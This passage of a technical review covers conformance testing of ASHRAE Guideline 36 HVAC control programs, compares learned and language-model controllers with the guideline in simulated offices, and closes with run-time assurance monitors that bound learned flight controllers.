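More troubling, the reference itself contained errors. The laboratory's programmers had written a test for each CDL block, but they found various programming errors and misreadings of the guideline only when they connected the sequences to a simulated building. One airflow loop had an integral time of 1,200 seconds, so long that the loop hardly corrected a steady error. The programmers fixed this and revised the older ASHRAE sequence used for comparison, mainly its minimum outdoor airflow. The simulated energy saving of Guideline 36 on the Chicago office floor then fell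 from 30 percent to 14 percent. A controller tested against the earlier CDL version would have had to reproduce the airflow loop error to conform.

### The NIST tests

Milesi Ferretti, Galler and colleagues (2019), in *Commissioning ASHRAE High-Performance Sequences of Operation*, used scripts to test a control program. They connected real controllers to a computer model of a small six-zone office, so that the simulated building responded to the controllers' commands. The program came from the research project that preceded Guideline 36, so they did not expect it to comply fully with the guideline. They wrote ten scripts for normal operation and fifteen for faults. The scripts read and overwrite values in the controllers through BACnet, the standard communication protocol for building equipment.

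At first, several overwritten values had no effect because the program took its inputs from internal variables that were not linked to the BACnet values. A tester could see the logic's outputs but could not change its inputs. The researchers had to alter the program before they could test it.

One script raised the supply-air temperature setpoint three times, by 2.8°C every 20 minutes, and then lowered it in the same steps. The measured temperature was within 0.4°C of the setpoint at the end of every step. The trim-and-respond test went less well. The script increased the airflow setpoints of two zones until the zones requested more pressure, then reduced the setpoints.

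| Minutes | Requests | Duct-pressure setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 124.4 Pa |
| 2 | 5 | 140 Pa |
| 4 | 6 | 155.5 Pa |
| 6 | not listed | 171.1 Pa |
| 8 | 0 | 155.5 Pa |
| 10 | not listed | 140 Pa |
| 12 | not listed | 124.4 Pa |

The pressure setpoint rose and fell by about 15.5 Pa per step, but each decrease should have been 12.4 Pa. The researchers counted four requests above the limit, which should have raised the response to its cap of about 32 Pa, but the program responded as if there were only one. All the entered parameters were correct, so checking the settings alone would not have revealed the fault. The researchers suspected that a fixed internal value was overriding them.

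The script was also flawed because it gave +15 Pa as the expected response at each rise. An automatic comparison with a tolerance of 1 Pa would therefore have passed all three. The researchers caught the error because they later compared the results with the guideline again.

The older program failed the freeze-protection test because it did not contain the guideline's freeze protection. In unoccupied mode, it correctly commanded the fan to stop but left the fan's speed command above zero, so checking only the speed command would have produced a false fault. Thirteen of the fifteen fault scripts triggered the correct alarms. The researchers didn't run the other two, because the program predated the alarms those scripts were meant to test.

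### A common method of test

Cheng and colleagues have since drafted a general method of test for Guideline 36 programs, using a modified version of NIST's software. It requires four inputs:

- a configuration file that selects the tests to run
- preset parameters, generally the guideline's defaults, which the tester must set on the controller
- a point map, which links each value named in the scripts to the matching BACnet value on that manufacturer's controller
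- the scripts, spreadsheets that give every control input and every expected output at each time step

At each step, the testbed writes the inputs to the controller, reads the outputs and compares each with its expected value. Every monitored point at every step counts as a separate test. The scripts group related steps into blocks, and each block begins with an unscored step that brings the controller to a known state.

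The known state matters for a zone's pressure request because the request starts when the damper is more than 95 percent open and ends only when it is less than 85 percent open. A simplified block for this rule could look like this:

| Step | Damper position | Expected requests |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | not scored |
| 1 | 90% | 0 |
| 2 | 97% | 1 |
| 3 | 90% | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 |

At 90 percent, the right answer is 0 in step 1 and 1 in step 3. If the block began at step 1 with a request still active from an earlier test, a correct program would fail.

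Cheng and colleagues piloted the method on one manufacturer's program for zone boxes with heating coils. They first had to modify the program slightly because many required points were not visible on the network or could not be overwritten, a few were missing, and one block needed replacing. Most of the early failures were false, caused by wrongly mapped points, testbed software, the scripts or the controller's configuration. As the team fixed these problems, the pass rate in each of four groups of tests rose above 90 percent. The remaining failures included some real mismatches between the program and the guideline, and more software problems.

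The team revised the scripts and software while running them on this same program, so the 90 percent figure describes the combination of test and program. The figure also does not measure how many faults the scripts would catch, which would require planting faults in a correct program, as Chen and colleagues did for PLC tests. Cheng and colleagues repeated only the point mapping for a second manufacturer's program, without serious difficulty. Statewide Electric ETP's *Automated Guideline 36 Validation*, the summary of the project behind the method, also mentions a pilot on an open-source implementation.

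Lawrence Berkeley and Pacific Northwest National Laboratories provide open-source software for running the scripts. The December 2025 release, *Guideline 36 Conformance Test v2.0* (Blum, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), adds a way for script writers to check that a script exercises the intended logic and that its expected values are accurate. Such a check could have exposed the +15 Pa in the NIST script, but it depends on a correct reference. Lawrence Berkeley's CDL block for trim and respond still uses the older form of the rule, so a program that follows the current text would fail against expected values generated from that block.

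In 2026, ASHRAE set up a committee, SPC 236, to turn the draft into a standard. The method can only test logic that somebody has written a script for, so it does not cover features that a manufacturer adds or changes that a designer makes for one building.

### Certified libraries in California

California's 2025 energy code, Title 24, requires the use of Guideline 36 programs, although no such standard exists yet. The California Energy Commission's *2025 Energy Code* summary lists duct-pressure reset, zone controls and economizers (dampers that cool a building with outdoor air) among the functions that must follow the guideline. Installers must start from a library of Guideline 36 programs that the commission has certified.

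For now, manufacturers vouch for their own libraries, a process Cheng and colleagues describe as self-attestation, with documents that demonstrate a good-faith effort. A company lists its product and version on a California Energy Commission form (2025) and declares under penalty of perjury that its information is accurate and complies with the code. Some manufacturers have voluntarily used the draft method of test to prepare. Automated Logic submitted its library on 19 December 2025. Its parent company, Carrier, locks and digitally signs the certified logic but leaves other parts of the program open to changes (*California Title 24 JA18 Compliance*).

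A signature can confirm that nobody has altered the certified program, but not that the equipment follows its output. If a learned controller can overwrite the duct-pressure setpoint over the network, the fan may follow that value instead of the one calculated by the certified trim-and-respond logic.

### Language models that write CDL

A language model could write the control program before it goes through any of these tests. Wan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Automating Modelica Module Generation Using Large Language Models* with four simple logic blocks ("and", "or", "not" and "switch") and five control modules. The modules switched a chiller on and off, controlled a bypass valve, set the speed of a cooling-tower fan, generated requests to a chiller plant and operated a relief damper.

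Wan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, given well-chosen instructions, produced logic blocks that compiled almost every time, while GPT-4o's never compiled when it received only a bare request. Bare requests also failed for nearly all the control modules, so they gave Claude the relevant parts of the CDL library and let it correct compiler errors. Experts then accepted 25 of 30 modules. The five rejected modules were all for the cooling-tower fan or the plant requests, and each needed an estimated one to eight hours of repair.

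Many errors reversed the direction of control. A bypass valve should open when too little water flows through a chiller, but the generated program closed it. Control of the relief damper, which should open when pressure in the building is too high, was also reversed. Such programs compile and run, so the error appears only in their behaviour. In other cases, the model mixed block names from different versions of the library. An automatic search for library blocks sometimes returned "or" instead of "and", because the description of "or" contained the word "and". The researchers replaced it with a search for exact names.

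They also asked a language model to judge whether the modules worked. It reliably noticed compilation errors but was poor at judging the modules' behaviour. In a comparison of two versions of the process, the two human experts gave different answers in four of the eight cases where both answered, either because the generated programs varied or because the experts read the tasks differently. The success rates are out of date because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. An independent check is still needed, and a conformance script would work well. A single test step that sets a low water flow and checks that the valve is open exposes the inverted program, whether a person or a model wrote it.

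### What the scripts would show about a learned controller

An engineer can test a CDL program written by a language model without changing the method, because it is still a conventional program. A controller that chooses commands itself is harder to test this way. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a controller using the Guideline 36 scripts, so any prediction of how one would perform rests on analysis.

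Setup is the first difficulty, because a neural network has no trim amount to preset and no request counter to map. The tester could supply some of the missing points from outside. Cheng and colleagues describe a retrofit in which a supervisory controller polls the zones and generates the requests, and a testbed could do the same from damper positions. But the learned controller may also use inputs that the scripts don't contain, such as a weather forecast or the past hour's temperatures. Someone would have to invent values for these inputs, and a controller that uses past temperatures would need a whole hour of consistent history to reach a known state.

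The scripted readings may be unlike anything in the network's training data. A script can hold duct pressure constant while the fan speeds up, or combine temperatures that never occur together in a working building. A conventional program applies the same formula to these readings as to any others, but a network may respond erratically. The tester should record such failures separately rather than dismiss them, because they are little evidence of how the network behaves on ordinary days but some evidence of how it behaves when a sensor is broken.

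A bench test script accepts only one expected answer at each step. With a tolerance of 5 Pa, a learned controller that lowers duct pressure by 72 Pa at once when an office empties would fail five of the six steps in a script based on trim and respond. Its 17 percent pass rate does not show whether the drop saves energy safely.

A high pass rate could be just as misleading. Suppose a set of scripts contains 200 checks, five of which concern freeze protection. A controller that copies the sequence perfectly but does nothing when a coil is about to freeze scores 97.5 percent. For conventional programs, engineers can investigate each failure and correct it. A learned controller would produce many harmless failures, and the serious ones would be easy to overlook. The tester therefore needs to sort the scripts beforehand. The NIST set could be divided like this:

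| Test | What the script expects | Use with a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze protection | Fans stop and the outdoor-air damper closes | Keep almost unchanged |
| Setback | The system leaves unoccupied mode when a zone gets too cold | Keep, but check that heating starts, whatever the mode is called |
| Supply-air temperature | The air follows each new setpoint | Keep if the controller accepts a setpoint |
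| Off mode | The fan stays off in unoccupied mode | Relax if the owner wants cooling at night before a hot day |
| Trim and respond | An exact change at each step | Replace with limits and directions |
| Parameters | Stored values match the guideline | Drop |

For trim and respond, the replacement can reuse the scripted inputs. In a step with no requests and a setpoint of 180 Pa, the script would accept any new setpoint from 25 to 180 Pa instead of only 168 Pa. The 72 Pa drop would pass, and a rise to 200 Pa would fail. The direction check that Wan and colleagues propose for generated programs works the same way. It requires that the bypass valve not close as the water flow falls further below its minimum, but it doesn't specify how far the valve should open.

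The fault rules in Guideline 36 are another source of properties, because most of them compare physical readings. One raises an alarm if the mixed air is colder or warmer than both of the air streams in it. Another raises one if the supply air is too cold with the heating valve fully open. These rules mainly detect broken equipment, and they work whatever chooses the commands. The rule against too many changes of operating state is more useful for judging a controller. NIST's script triggered it by switching between two cooling modes eight times within an hour. A learned controller that keeps switching modes would set off the same alarm, even if each command was within its limits. This rule addresses unstable control more directly than a 12 Pa limit on each fall, but it covers the air handler's modes and not the zone dampers.

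If designers paste the sequence and its parameters into a language-model controller's instructions, the original scripts can test whether the model follows the sequence. But the model's answers may vary between runs. If it has an independent 1 percent chance of error at each step, it completes a block of 50 steps without an error only about 60 percent of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$). One error-free run is therefore weak evidence, so the tester would have to repeat each block many times and report how often each step fails.

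Even a well-sorted set of scripts can't show whether the 72 Pa drop is a good idea. The scripts fix the damper positions, so the dampers can't respond to the lower pressure and the tests won't reveal any oscillation. The laboratory's programmers had the same problem when their block-by-block tests missed errors that a simulated building exposed. The NIST arrangement, in which a simulated building responds to a real controller, would let the dampers respond, and it could work with any controller that reads the same sensors and sends the same commands.

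## Simulation experiments: learned and language-model controllers compared with Guideline 36

In a closed-loop simulation, the rooms and dampers respond to every command, so an engineer can see effects that would not appear in a script with fixed readings. Researchers have used such simulations mainly to test whether learned controllers outperform Guideline 36. They compare electricity use, temperature and air quality, but seldom check whether the learned controller follows any particular part of the guideline.

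### Five controllers in one simulated office

*Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) compared five controllers on a simulated air handler that cools four office zones in Tokyo. The test covered 8:00 to 18:00 on the five weekdays from 28 July to 1 August 2025, with recorded weather and a different occupancy schedule each day. The simulator computes airflow, heat and CO2 from physical equations, but the researchers did not calibrate it to a real building.

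The baseline uses trim and respond for the duct pressure and the supply-air temperature, plus the researchers' own control loops for the zone dampers and ventilation. The other controllers set seven commands directly every five minutes: four zone dampers, the outdoor-air damper, the chilled-water valve and the fan speed. One is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator on July 2024 weather. Another is GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, which had no training on the building. The last two use gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller OpenAI model that an owner can run on local hardware, one without extra training for this task and one with it.

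The instructions for both language models were to keep every zone between 25 and 27°C, limit CO2, minimise outdoor air and electricity, and keep at least one zone damper fully open. The damper instruction is the idea behind Guideline 36's pressure reset, so it gave the models part of the engineers' knowledge. Shioda and colleagues did not measure how much this instruction helped. GPT-5 did not always follow it. At 09:20 on 29 July, for example, its most open damper was only 90 percent open.

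| Controller | Electricity | Outdoor air | Time within 25–27°C | Time at or below 1000 ppm CO2 | Highest CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Guideline 36 | 417.2 kWh | 69,378 kg | 90.1% | 97.3% | 1083 ppm |
| Reinforcement learning | 398.6 kWh (−4.5%) | 73,472 kg | 97.6% | 99.98% | 1007 ppm |
| GPT-5, first run | 388.2 kWh (−6.9%) | 63,963 kg | 97.4% | 95.0% | 1033 ppm |
| gpt-oss-20b | 440.7 kWh (+5.6%) | 72,124 kg | 83.0% | 88.2% | 1201 ppm |
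| gpt-oss-20b, extra training | 443.6 kWh (+6.3%) | 71,842 kg | 79.8% | 87.5% | 1180 ppm |

The percentages of time cover every minute in every zone during working hours. Over three runs, GPT-5 saved between 6.8 and 7.4 percent of the baseline's electricity and met the CO2 limit 92.7 to 95.0 percent of the time. The reinforcement-learning controller saved less electricity but beat the baseline on every temperature and CO2 measure. It had an advantage over GPT-5 because it had trained for 10,000 simulated days on the same building model used in the test. Much stronger language models than GPT-5 have appeared since, so its result probably understates what a current model can do.

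GPT-5 saved electricity by moving less air and cooling it more. In the first run, the fan used 42.7 kWh (68.3 in the baseline) and the chiller used 317.1 kWh (333.5 in the baseline), but the pump used more, at 28.5 kWh (15.3 in the baseline). Pump electricity ranged from 23.3 to 36.4 kWh across runs, while total electricity differed by only 0.6 percent. If a test required GPT-5's outputs to closely match those of its previous run, GPT-5 could therefore fail even though the owner's electricity bill would be almost the same.

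### How the CO2 measure decides the winner

According to the table, GPT-5 exceeded the CO2 limit more often than the baseline but had a lower peak. The two controllers compare differently on other measures, all from the first run.

| Measure | Baseline | GPT-5 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at or below 1000 ppm | 97.3% | 95.0% | Baseline |
| Total exceedance, five days | 124.8 ppm·h | 52.8 ppm·h | GPT-5 |
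| Total exceedance, first four days | 45.6 ppm·h | 52.3 ppm·h | Baseline |
| Highest reading | 1083 ppm | 1033 ppm | GPT-5 |
| Ever above 1050 ppm | Yes | No | GPT-5 |

Total exceedance combines the size and length of each violation, so a zone at 1010 ppm for one hour adds 10 ppm·h. Under the baseline, zones were above the limit for about 5.4 of the 200 zone-hours in the five days, by 23 ppm on average. Under GPT-5, they were above it for about 10.1 zone-hours, by an average of 5 ppm, which is smaller than the error of an ordinary CO2 sensor.

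Much of the baseline's five-day CO2 exceedance comes from zone 1 on 1 August, which contributed 77.6 ppm·h. That day was cooler and more humid, and the baseline cooled one zone to 23.2°C and let CO2 build up in zone 1. Shioda and colleagues suggest that the baseline's settings may not have suited the lighter load. Without that day, GPT-5 has the larger exceedance but still uses 6.3 percent less electricity than the baseline.

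If an engineer wrote the limit as a strict property, $G\,(\text{CO2} \le 1000)$, all five controllers would fail, including the reinforcement-learning controller, which exceeded the limit for only two or three zone-minutes out of 12,000. If the limit were 1050 ppm, the reinforcement-learning controller and all three GPT-5 runs would pass and the baseline would fail. Japan's building hygiene standard sets the limit at 1000 ppm, but someone still has to decide how far and for how long CO2 must exceed it to count as a violation.

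The controllers also had different CO2 targets. The baseline's target was 950 ppm, to leave a margin. GPT-5's instructions gave a target of 1000 ppm and an upper limit of 1050 ppm. The reinforcement-learning controller's reward included a penalty that rose smoothly around 1000 ppm and a heavy extra penalty above 1100 ppm. The researchers added GPT-5's upper limit after early trials with only the 1000 ppm target, in which it tended to hold CO2 near 900 ppm.

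This matters for the energy result because outdoor air reached 35°C and the chiller had to cool the air that came in. GPT-5 used 7.8 percent less outdoor air than the baseline, so some of its saving may come from the looser target. The reinforcement-learning controller saved electricity while using 5.9 percent more outdoor air, which shows that a controller can save without cutting ventilation, but not how much of GPT-5's saving came from cutting it. Running the baseline with a 1000 ppm setpoint, or GPT-5 with a 950 ppm target, would largely answer this question.

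### Commands that pass every range check

Limits on individual commands gave little protection against the small model's errors. During its extra training, gpt-oss-20b produced 12,186 valid commands, none of which needed clipping. In one logged step after training, zone 3 was too warm and its damper and the chilled-water valve were already fully open, but the model lowered the fan speed from 0.70 to 0.60 and cut the outdoor-air damper from 0.60 to 0.05. Its written reasoning included "we don't have dynamic model. We'll assume it's okay."

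One of the trim and respond properties is that duct pressure must not fall while more than I zones are requesting air. With four zones, the default for I rounds to zero, and zone 3's fully open damper counts as a request, so a shield that applied the same rule to fan speed would have blocked this drop.

But the shield would also interfere with good control. If a controller follows the instruction to keep one damper fully open, a request is always active, so under the rule it can never slow the fan. The reinforcement-learning controller kept a damper nearly fully open for most of 28 July while it reduced the fan speed towards evening, and its rooms stayed within the comfort range. An open damper is evidence of need in Guideline 36 because the zone's own loop opens it when the room needs air, but this no longer holds when a learned controller sets the dampers itself.

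The engineer would have to restate the property in terms of the condition the request represented. One candidate is that the fan must not slow down while a zone with a fully open damper is above 27°C. This rule would block the small model's command and would allow the evening slowdown. It would still forbid a few sensible moves, such as slowing the fan while supplying much colder air.

Shioda and colleagues gave the small model its extra training by scoring the commands it proposed. They first considered scoring them with the part of the reinforcement-learning controller that estimates how much reward will follow an action, which needs less computation than simulation. In a small check before the training, this estimator picked the best of the proposed commands at only 5 of 10 moments, so the researchers instead scored each valid command by simulating the rest of the day. A larger check after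 the training, with 470 proposed commands, confirmed their choice. The estimates had a correlation of 0.9995 with the simulated results, but the estimator picked the best command at only 7 of 30 moments. Reward adds up over the rest of the day, so far more of it follows a command at 08:20 than one at 17:20. The correlation mostly reflected such differences between moments rather than differences between the commands proposed at the same moment. An engineer who pools a learned controller's agreement with a control sequence over a whole year could be misled in the same way.

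Even with the simulated scores, the model did not improve in the single training run of 200 steps. It also predicted the effects of its commands poorly. In one case, opening the outdoor-air damper wider lowered the simulated CO2 in zone 1 by 63 ppm within five minutes, but the model predicted 970.15 ppm for both damper positions. It did better when it could reason before answering, but still got the direction of the change right only about half the time. Shioda and colleagues do not claim that the poor predictions caused the training to fail.

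### Learned control of the air handler alone

A learned controller can also replace only part of a sequence. In *Deploying deep reinforcement learning for low-level HVAC control in multi-zone buildings*, Savino, Razzano and colleagues (2025) kept Guideline 36 logic for the zone boxes. Their learned controllers set the central air handler's fan speed, outdoor-air and return-air dampers, and coil valve every 15 minutes. The simulated building, which has four classrooms and a corridor, copies a real one at the Politecnico di Torino, except that the real building has five rooftop units instead of a central air handler.

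The researchers trained two versions of the controller, one that received the temperature of every zone and one that received only the total amounts by which zones were above and below the comfort range. They trained both for a building in use all day, then tested them without retraining on days when the building was used only in the afternoon or only in the morning.

| Season and hours of use | Guideline 36 | Learned, every zone | Learned, totals only |
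|---|---|---|---|
| Winter, all day | 30,149 kWh | −15.9% | −14.4% |
| Winter, afternoon | 14,815 kWh | +3.9% | −0.4% |
| Winter, morning | 16,885 kWh | −3.8% | +0.7% |
| Summer, all day | 4,047 kWh | −17.4% | −17.3% |
| Summer, afternoon | 1,991 kWh | −18.9% | +9.8% |
| Summer, morning | 1,143 kWh | −16.3% | −10.4% |

The learned controllers saved energy in winter because they warmed more of the air centrally with a heat pump, which delivers more heat per unit of electricity than the electric heaters in the zone boxes. Under Guideline 36, the air handler supplied air at a nearly constant temperature, and those heaters did most of the warming, using 24,665 of the 30,149 kWh. An engineer could probably write a rule that does much the same as the learned controllers.

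The 17 percent saving partly reflects when Savino and colleagues stopped tuning the controller. They adjusted the reward weights by trial and error until the saving was about 17 percent with acceptable comfort and CO2. The test periods of about two months also included the month used for training. Schedules the controller had not been trained on are a harder test, and on these the results ranged from a saving of 19 percent to an increase of 10 percent. The increase occurred because the controller cooled the building before people arrived. This worked when they arrived at 8 a.m., but when they arrived at 2 p.m., the controller cooled empty rooms in the heat of the day for over 74 hours during the summer.

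According to the researchers, the learned controllers adapted to the new schedules by themselves, whereas the baseline needed manual recalibration. But the learned controllers' inputs included the times until people arrive and leave, so somebody has to enter the new schedule for them too. According to the paper's abstract, the learned controllers had fewer temperature violations, but the summer results show a slight increase, mainly in places such as the corridor. The baseline did worse on CO2. In winter, its CO2 levels occasionally exceeded 1600 ppm early in the day, probably because its fixed schedule started the ventilation late.

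Savino and colleagues chose to control the equipment directly partly because of an earlier multi-zone simulation study by Lu, Fu and O'Neill, *Benchmarking high performance HVAC rule-based controls with advanced intelligent controllers* (2023). In that study, the learned controller chose setpoints for conventional loops to follow. According to Savino and colleagues, the learned setpoints had no clear advantage over Guideline 36 in energy or comfort.

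If this holds more widely, the controllers that are easiest to check against the guideline may offer the least benefit, because a learned setpoint is easier to compare with trim and respond than a learned fan speed. That would be awkward for anyone using the guideline as a specification. The evidence is thin because it comes from comparing different buildings and different training. Savino and colleagues did not train a setpoint version in their own model and list that comparison as future work.

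### Turning a learned policy into readable rules

Another way to make a learned controller easier to check is to replace it with something an engineer can read, usually a decision tree, which applies a few yes-or-no tests to the readings to choose a command. An, Ding and Du presented an early version for buildings in *Go beyond black-box policies* (2024), aiming to make HVAC control interpretable and verifiable. Shioda and colleagues cite it as an example of extracting readable trees from opaque controllers.

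In *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis with ASHRAE*, Razzano, Brandi and colleagues (2025) compared such rules with Guideline 36. They simulated a small five-zone office in Turin during July. Their network set the chilled-water temperature and the positions of the cooling valve and outdoor-air damper every half hour, while a 2006 ASHRAE sequence ran the fan and the zone boxes. They recorded the trained network's behavior over the month and fitted one tree to each of the three commands, giving 22 rules in total.

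| Controller | Electricity | Temperature violations |
|---|---|---|
| ASHRAE 2006 sequence | 1179 kWh | 9.9°C |
| Guideline 36 | 1146 kWh | 14.8°C |
| Neural network | 938 kWh | 0.6°C |
| Extracted rules | 967 kWh | 4.1°C |

Comfort violations are the summed deviations from the range of 23 to 25°C. The rules used only 3 percent more electricity than the network and 16 percent less than Guideline 36. They had about seven times the network's comfort violations, but still far fewer than either published sequence. Razzano and colleagues did not use CO2 as a measure and relied on a fixed minimum opening of the outdoor-air damper for air quality.

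The seven rules for the chilled water fit in a short table.

| Rule | Supply air | Further conditions | Chilled water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 13°C | Core-zone damper more than 68% open | 11.0°C |
| 2 | Below 13°C | Damper at most 68% open; outdoors below 19°C in two hours | 11.5°C |
| 3 | Below 13°C | Damper at most 68% open; at least 19°C in two hours and above 23°C in four | 12.5°C |
| 4 | Below 13°C | Damper at most 68% open; at least 19°C in two hours and at most 23°C in four | 11.0°C |
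| 5 | 13°C or more | East zone above 24°C | 12.0°C |
| 6 | 13 to 14.5°C | East zone at most 24°C | 13.0°C |
| 7 | 14.5°C or more | East zone at most 24°C | 14.0°C |

Razzano and colleagues judged the rules by performance and did not verify them formally, but a reader can check several properties by hand. The chilled water always stays between 11 and 14°C, because no rule sets a temperature outside that range. However, the rules do not guarantee that the water gets no warmer while any zone is too hot. If the west zone is at 28°C, the east zone is at 23.5°C and the supply air warms from 14 to 15°C, the controller switches from rule 6 to rule 7 and raises the water temperature from 13 to 14°C, because no rule uses the west zone's temperature. In the simulated July, the zones may have warmed and cooled together closely enough for this not to matter, but it could matter if a crowded meeting heated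 the west zone.

Rules 3 and 4 are also odd because they raise the water temperature when the forecast for four hours ahead is above 23°C, while the two published sequences in the same study lower it in hot weather. The forecast may stand in for the time of day, since rule 3 applied mostly from mid-morning to early afternoon. An HVAC engineer who saw this rule would at least want an explanation, and nobody could have spotted it in the network's weights.

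Rule 7 never took effect when the rules ran the building. The researchers had fitted the trees to conditions that arose under the network, and small differences in control produced slightly different conditions. They used the same simulated July to train the network, extract the rules and test them, and they gave the controllers perfect weather forecasts. How the rules would behave in a cool August is therefore unknown.

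An even simpler extraction turns the learned policy into a timetable. In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues recorded a trained network's commands over 14-day periods in a simulated office building and averaged them over blocks of 2, 4 or 8 hours. Performance hardly dropped, probably because buildings warm and cool slowly. Even averages over a whole week did better than the building's existing schedule, so they concluded that the schedule was inefficient. They tested each timetable on the same two weeks used to derive it, so it already reflected the weather in the test period.

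A timetable is very easy to check because an engineer can compare every entry with the permitted range. But it doesn't respond to the building, so it can satisfy a property such as "the setpoint does not fall while zones are sending pressure requests" only by chance. Razzano's rules do respond, and an engineer could write them in CDL and run scripts against them like any other sequence.

Extraction may not always be necessary. The networks that Savino and colleagues trained have 256 nodes in four layers of 64, slightly fewer than the collision-avoidance networks analysed with Reluplex in 2017, and use the same ReLU function. A current verifier could probably prove or refute simple statements about them, for example that the outdoor-air damper never closes beyond a given point while CO2 is above 1000 ppm.

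### What "Guideline 36" means as a baseline

Each of these comparisons depends on how well the researchers built and tuned the losing side.

| Study | What stands in for Guideline 36 | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Shioda and colleagues | Trim and respond for duct pressure and supply-air temperature | Zone and CO2 loops, and all numerical settings |
| Savino and colleagues | Sequences for the air handler and the zone boxes | The air handler, which the real building lacks, and recalibration for each schedule |
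| Razzano and colleagues | Sequences for the air handler and the zone boxes | A weather-based rule for the chilled water |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Nothing; the baseline is the building's own schedule | – |

In the Tokyo simulation, the duct-pressure setpoint starts at 500 Pa and cannot go below 250 Pa, compared with guideline defaults of 120 and 25 Pa. The higher values may be right, because the simulated ducts need much more pressure than the defaults allow for. But if the baseline setpoint was often at the 250 Pa minimum, part of GPT-5's fan saving came from that minimum and not from the trim-and-respond logic. GPT-5 reduced fan energy by 25.6 kWh, and its net saving was 28.9 kWh.

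Savino and colleagues cite the 2021 edition of Guideline 36, but they modelled it with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's Buildings Library, so their baseline probably follows the older form of trim and respond. It therefore probably differs slightly from the text that ASHRAE now sells, though this may have had little effect on the result.

Guideline 36's savings over older sequences vary widely, which suggests how much the implementation and the building matter. Razzano and colleagues cite simulations in which it saved an average of 31 percent of HVAC energy compared with simple rules. Wetter and colleagues' corrected figure for one Chicago office floor was 14 percent. In Razzano's own simulation, Guideline 36 saved 3 percent compared with the 2006 sequence and had more temperature violations. Differences in climate, season and the choice of older sequence explain some of this spread.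 Still, a controller that beats Guideline 36 by 18 percent in a model where the guideline saves so little would not necessarily beat a well-tuned installation.

A claim to have beaten Guideline 36 can mean that a controller used less energy than the complete sequences with suitable settings, a homemade controller containing two of the guideline's reset rules, or a badly configured sequence. Researchers could make the claim more specific by running the conformance scripts on their baseline before the comparison and publishing its settings. They could also put as much effort into tuning the baseline as into adjusting a reward or a prompt.

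### Conditions the simulations leave out

Each of these experiments measures relative performance in one model, usually in ordinary weather and with working equipment. None of the three comparisons with Guideline 36 included a stuck damper, a failed sensor or a lost network connection. Long sections of a published sequence deal with such faults and bring no benefit in a test without them, so a learned controller that replaces those sections can look better for that reason alone.

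Freeze protection is an example. For January in Turin, Savino and colleagues gave their winter controllers direct command of the outdoor-air damper and the coil valve. The reward has terms for energy, zone temperature and CO2, but none for a coil about to freeze. Their results don't show whether the controllers would have let one freeze.

Real rooms may also differ from simulated ones in smaller ways. Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, ran a learned controller for nine days in a test cell in Berkeley, where heated mannequins and injected CO2 simulated office workers. The controller kept the room comfortable in some situations but not in others. Language models have been tested even less in real rooms. Of the 66 studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed, four reached the pilot stage and none reported sustained operation.

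A tester could run some of the missing tests in a simulator with little effort. Shioda and colleagues' simulator can save its complete state and restart from it with different commands, so the tester could give every controller the same fault at the same moment. Suppose the CO2 sensors stick at 600 ppm while the rooms fill up. The baseline would reduce the outdoor air, but its loop never closes the outdoor-air damper below 10 percent. The learned controllers may go down to 5 percent, and GPT-5 has instructions to minimise outdoor air. The simulator's own minimum airflow would reduce the difference, so the tester would have to switch it off to see what each controller does on its own.

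## Aircraft trials: learned functions bounded by monitors and conventional control laws

Unlike the controllers in those simulated offices, a learned function in an aircraft can hurt people if it fails, so designers have to assume that it will sometimes be wrong in flight. They usually use run-time assurance, which pairs a monitor with a trusted backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the emerging dominant approach to enforcing safety in real autonomous systems. Envelope limits, such as a maximum angle of attack, can determine when the monitor acts, and a conventional control law can then fly the aircraft.

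### While the backup can still recover

The arrangement repeats a short cycle, often many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where that command will take the aircraft by the next check.
3. If the backup could still keep the aircraft safe from there, the switch passes the command on.
4. Otherwise the switch sends the backup's command.

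Everything rests on the condition in step 3. It is stricter than staying within limits, because an aircraft can be within every limit and already be lost. A drone five metres from a wall at 20 metres a second has not hit anything yet. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the allowed states, where a limit $\varphi(x) \ge 0$ holds now, from the safe states, where it will go on holding. If $x_b(t)$ is the state that the backup reaches $t$ seconds after taking over in state $x$, the safe set is

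$$C_S = \{\,x : \varphi(x_b(t)) \ge 0 \text{ for all } t \ge 0\,\}.$$

If the aircraft starts in $C_S$ and the monitor passes only commands that keep it there, the backup always has a safe maneuver available. This argument does not depend on how the untrusted controller works, so it applies equally to a neural network and a human pilot.

Suppose the drone is flying toward the wall at 20 m/s and the backup can brake at 4 m/s². The drone needs $20^2/(2 \times 4) = 50$ metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.5 seconds and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, the drone can travel 16 metres before it starts to slow, so the monitor has to intervene 66 metres from the wall. This assumes a steady speed. If an untrusted controller accelerates at 4 m/s² throughout those 0.8 seconds, the drone covers 17.3 metres, reaches 23.2 m/s and needs another 67.3 metres to stop, which raises the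 threshold to about 85 metres.

Engineers can compute the safe set before the flight and store it, or have the monitor simulate the backup's manoeuvre during flight. Storing the set reduces computation in the air but becomes impractical for complicated aircraft. Simulation handles new obstacles better, although its predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go.

### Switching and filtering

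The switch to the backup controller is abrupt, because the drone follows the learned controller until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. If the learned controller regains control as soon as the drone is safe again, it may accelerate at once, and the two controllers can alternate rapidly. Designers can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until a release condition holds, such as a clear path ahead.

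Filtering instead changes each command as little as safety allows. Let $u_{des}$ be the command that the learned controller wants, and let the aircraft move according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$. The designer needs a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. At each step the filter solves

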